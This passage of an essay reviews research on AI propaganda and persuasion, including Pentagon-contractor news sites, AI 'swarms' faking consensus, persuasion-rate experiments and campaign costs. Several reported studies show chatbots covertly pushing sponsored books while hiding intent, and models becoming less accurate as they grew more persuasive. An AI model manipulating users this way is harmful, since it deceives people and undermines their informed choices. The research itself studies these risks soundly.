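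The clearest case for DiResta's distinction between making and distributing propaganda hardly involves AI. In 2022 she and other researchers exposed more than a hundred fake accounts linked to the Pentagon, which had attracted almost no engagement. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examines a newer network of seven news sites linked to Pentagon contractors. The sites' posts had over 67 million views on X. One site, *Entorno Diario*, got more than 56 million of them from 227 tweets in Spanish, or about 250,000 views per tweet. Its English account posted similar material and averaged 18 views. X keeps no full public archive of advertisements, so DiResta inferred from the pattern of views that somebody had paid for the Spanish audience. Google's records, however, show a military contractor buying advertisements for all seven sites.

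Most of what *Entorno Diario* published was true. DiResta recovered 553 of its articles, about 70 per cent of which mentioned China, and none seemed to show China's role in Latin America favourably. A closer check of 42 articles found only one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of stories and the facts the site put together. One article connected a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take the victim to a hospital further away.

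Bernays would have found this more familiar than a bot farm, because the facts were mostly real and few readers could tell who was paying. It also weakens the idea that platforms gave everyone the same means, since anyone can open an account but a government contractor can buy tens of millions of views for one. Nobody has shown that those views changed opinions, and DiResta remains unsure about the effect of AI. According to the summary of her October 2026 article *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, AI can produce more and better propaganda, but questions remain about whether such campaigns influence the public.

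### Crowds that do not exist

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry about a different use of AI. They describe groups of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with each other and adapt to the people they meet, with little human supervision. Such accounts could create a "synthetic consensus", the false impression that most people agree on something.

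People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. That is reasonable when the others made up their own minds, because their separate errors tend to cancel out. A thousand accounts run by one operator add no more information than a single account, but a reader who takes them for a thousand people will give them far too much weight. Bernays persuaded real leaders and relied on their real followers, whereas this operator would create group pressure by inventing the followers.

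The idea is not new, since DiResta described a cruder version in 2018 as "manufactured consensus". Schroeder and colleagues argue that the execution would be new, because older bots could be detected by their repetition of the same words at the same times. They present the harms as conditional, and their article contains the best evidence against being too alarmed. On Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that relying on human staff limited how fast that operation could work and learn, and that its aims may also have included spreading distrust.

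That reply assumes that a faster operation would have reached more people who were open to persuasion, and nobody has tested this on a real platform. New accounts start with no followers, however well they write. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that they could join communities and earn trust over a long time. This might work in small groups, where a few dozen regular voices can look like a majority and outsiders would find it hard to notice. It could backfire in large public feeds. Schroeder and colleagues also expect that users tired of fake posts may turn back to celebrities and established news outlets. People who already have an audience would then become more valuable to propagandists, as they were to Bernays.

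### Opinion as something to design

Nadav Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (December 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what a ruling elite would do if AI made persuasion cheap. It does not cover accounts or messages. In the model, a policy needs majority support, and the elite can pay to shift public opinion. The elite also has to plan ahead, because it may want something different later.

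If 80 per cent of the public supports a policy that the elite wants to drop, the elite has to change the minds of more than 30 per cent of the public to win a majority. If support is at 52 per cent, changing the minds of 3 per cent is enough. An elite that expects to change its own position therefore has a reason to keep the public close to evenly divided, and Kunievsky finds that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split. When two opposed elites take turns in power, however, each may want to build a majority too large for its rival to reverse easily, so cheaper persuasion can make the public either more or less divided.

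The model assumes that elites can buy changes of opinion at a predictable price, which Bernays claimed to his clients but never demonstrated. Few of Lazarsfeld's Ohio voters switched sides during a campaign, but the model does not need an all-powerful persuader, because small effects would be enough in a public that was already evenly split. It does need an elite that can plan years ahead and act together, and real governments often struggle to do either.

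### Chatbots as persuaders and as researchers

An article in *Psychiatric Times* in January 2026 directly links Bernays to chatbots. Both may serve a hidden interest, since a user may not know what a chatbot's owner wants from the conversation. But the link is less direct than the article suggests, because Bernays avoided arguing with the householder and instead changed what the people around him did, whereas a chatbot talks to one person alone and can answer his objections. If chatbots turn out to be persuasive, that would be evidence for one-on-one argument, a method Bernays mostly didn't use.

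Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, starts from Lippmann and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that chatbots may become the intelligence bureaus Lippmann wanted. The bureaus would have reported mainly to officials, whereas a chatbot can explain a budget or a medical trial to anyone who asks. It can also draw on expert work that few people would read themselves.

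The difficulty is where a chatbot gets its facts. Lippmann's researchers would have been independent, with legal access to official papers. A chatbot relies mostly on what other people have published, and it belongs to a company. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on topics that mainstream news had barely covered. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten. The researchers chose those topics because they expected problems, so this isn't the models' general error rate. DiResta described the same kind of data void in 2018, but the user now gets one confident answer instead of a page of links.

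AI tools can also repeat falsehoods about recent news. In October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

Accurate answers can also leave out important information. When users on X asked the chatbot Grok about posts from *Entorno Diario* and its sister sites, it checked the individual claims, many of which were true. It did not identify the sites as funded by the American government in any of the replies that DiResta reviewed. Williams could fairly answer that most people ask about well-covered subjects, where a chatbot may be a better guide than a social media feed, but someone who asks only whether a story is true will still not learn who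 paid to put it in front of them.

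## How much AI adds when it is measured

Researchers who study AI persuasion can choose at random who sees a message and compare those people with people who don't see it, which nobody did for the 1929 march. "How much AI adds" can still mean the share of viewers a message convinces, the cost of producing and delivering it, or the number of people it reaches.

### Persuasion per message

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, reviewed field studies of advertising, political campaigns, news and fundraising. Where they could, they converted the results into a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received a message and did not already agree with it:

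persuasion rate = (share acting in the treated group − share acting in the control group) ÷ (difference in exposure between the groups × share not already convinced)

A small rise in turnout can reflect a high rate of persuasion. Suppose leaflets raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10 per cent of the treated group received one and 80 per cent of people would have voted anyway. The leaflets then persuaded half of the people they could have persuaded (0.01 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.5). This measure is rough and, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, often overstates the true rate.

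*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of AI, a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults about claims such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Before answering, some people read an article from a real covert campaign that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. Others read an article on the same topic that GPT-3 had written from a sentence or two of the original and three sample articles.

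Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the human propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Everyone in the treated groups saw an article, so the persuasion rate is the increase in agreement divided by the 75.6 per cent who were not already convinced. That is 23.0 ÷ 75.6, or about 30 per cent, for the human text and 19.1 ÷ 75.6, or about 25 per cent, for GPT-3. When a person improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7 per cent, a persuasion rate of about 37 per cent. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the human propaganda was also weak, since only 38.7 per cent of its readers found it trustworthy.

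These rates look high compared with what human campaigns achieve in the field. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review, door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 had a persuasion rate of 15.6 per cent for getting people to vote, while the rate for mailed cards was 1.0 per cent. When Fox News arrived on local cable systems before the 2000 election, it won over about 11.6 per cent of the audience that was not already Republican. Many advertising experiments found no detectable effect on sales. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections.

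But the field studies mostly measured what people did, often weeks later, whereas Goldstein's team asked people whether they agreed with a claim just after they read an article making it. A fair comparison needs AI and human persuaders in the same experiment.

In the first such comparisons, AI was no more persuasive overall than material made by people. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. Each raised support by about 13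 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger project on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points further than a control group, and GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5. These point differences do not translate directly into the share of people persuaded.

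A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Many people fear arguments tailored to the individual, but tailoring added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg's team also trained a second model to choose the most promising of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

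It is harder to change people's minds about presidential candidates than about policies. In a study by Lin and colleagues, also published in December 2025, in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The smaller shift fits a pattern in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review, where messages had more effect on people who knew less to begin with.

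Lin's team compared the chatbots with campaign advertisements using advertisement effects from earlier studies of other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared them directly in August 2025. Four chatbots raised support for the same college-fees policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Part of that difference may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbots, since the advertisement lasted no more than a minute and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns. The instruction to supply facts does not always increase persuasion, as it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in this study.

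*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the human side its best chance. It tested six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against five groups of people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The people being persuaded were not told whether their partner was human.

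| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve by a statistically reliable amount. The AI normally answered with 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were largely unable to tell them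 apart.

AI was also more persuasive than professional fundraisers when money was at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 and the fundraisers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7, although the fundraisers had to type, which is not how they usually work.

The effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity appeal, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

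The experiment closest to Bernays's trade was about selling books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a title using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, and when a chatbot was instructed to push them, 61.2 per cent did. Compared with the neutral chatbot, that is a persuasion rate of 47 per cent (34.4 ÷ 73.2).

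Only 22 per cent of people who talked to the pushy chatbot noticed any bias. Its success rate fell to 55.5 per cent with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the drop could be due to chance. When instructed to hide its intent, the chatbot sold fewer sponsored books (40.7 per cent), but only about 15 per cent of people noticed any bias.

Bernays wanted to create new demand, while these customers had already come for a book. The experiment also did not test human booksellers, and a good one might have done just as well as the AI.

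### What a convert costs

In an invented example, a message costs $1 per reader to write and $4 per reader to distribute, and it convinces 5 per cent of readers. Each convert costs $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. If AI cuts the writing cost to one cent per reader, a convert costs $4.01 ÷ 0.05, or about $80. If AI also doubles the success rate, the cost falls to about $40. When distribution is the main expense, doubling the success rate saves more than making the message cheaper to write.

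Early estimates covered only the cost of writing the content. Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) calculated that a highly reliable model could cut a propagandist's content costs by up to 70 per cent. A model could save money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable.

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, posed as an American news outlet and mixed invented stories about Ukraine with articles taken from other sites. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied those articles word for word. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant, and sometimes published the model's comments on its instructions along with the text. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier period before AI, and that its articles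 covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, articles from before and after the change were about equally persuasive.

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else at the site may have changed at the same time. The AI replaced copying and pasting, which was already almost free. The operators gained a larger and more varied site that looked more like a real newspaper, but the study did not measure whether more people read it.

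*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found similar savings in India and Taiwan, where AI helped propagandists work across languages and media and avoid detection. Deception was not its main use. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because that reduced their legal and reputational risks.

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used the teacher's video also put a price on a persuaded voter. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that one conversation in twenty would produce a lasting supporter, as in their survey experiment, which made the cost per supporter $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered it to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, an online survey panel, lowered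 it to $48. The researchers estimated $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. The published version, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

This result depends heavily on how much persuasion is assumed to weaken outside a survey, so the study doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. Chen's team reduced the advertisement's effect to 1 per cent of what they had measured, because people pay less attention at home than in a survey, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect. The most pessimistic of the twelve experts they consulted suggested 1 per cent. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per supporter. If the chatbot worked only half as well on the public as on survey participants, its cost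 would double to between $96 and $148.

Computing made up little more than 1 per cent of the $3.68, and nearly all the rest was spent on getting people to start talking.

AI saves much more money when it replaces a human conversation than when it replaces a written article. An article costs the same to write whether ten people read it or a million, but a one-to-one conversation takes someone's time for each person reached. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg's team paid ordinary persuaders, a fourteen-minute chat costs £2.80 in wages, while a shorter chat with Chen's chatbot cost five cents.

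### Reach, and life outside the experiment

Chen's figures also show how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote it at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 supporters. Prolific's entire American panel would yield 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters on the 1 per cent assumption, or nearly 300,000 on the experts' median. Chen's team concluded that the traditional method is still easier to scale up, which agrees with DiResta's view that distribution is the scarce part.

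A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to seek out an audience, because its users start the conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. In Salvi's experiment, the shop controlled the chatbot, so the shop didn't have to pay for anyone's attention. An outside propagandist would have to buy that access or publish material on topics where the chatbot finds little else.

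The experiments also leave out much of what surrounds a real campaign. Participants were mostly people who had signed up for paid surveys, and in the contest with debaters the median conversation lasted fourteen minutes. Nobody argued the other side. In an election, a rival could use the same models, and much of the effect might then cancel out. On the other hand, most of these studies tested a single conversation, while regular chatbot users have many, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

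Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to the usual method, the randomised trial. Their evidence comes from chatbots that try to talk people out of conspiracy theories, but much of it also applies to propaganda. A trial normally gives everyone in a group the same treatment, whereas a chatbot produces a different conversation for each person. An average can also hide people who resist. One participant wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and others dismissed the chatbot as naive. Wardle and colleagues add that almost all the research has been in English and in richer countries.

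Even if every conversation was different, random assignment can still show that the conversations changed people's answers on average. The criticism is stronger against explanations of *why* the answers changed, and against applying the numbers to people who think of chatbots differently. How people think of chatbots can also change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that giving some participants a short general warning before a model tried to change their views offered some protection.

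Counts of AI use do not fill these gaps. The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, 27 per cent of which involved AI. That share could rise because propagandists had replaced human writers with AI, even if no more people read or believed the result.
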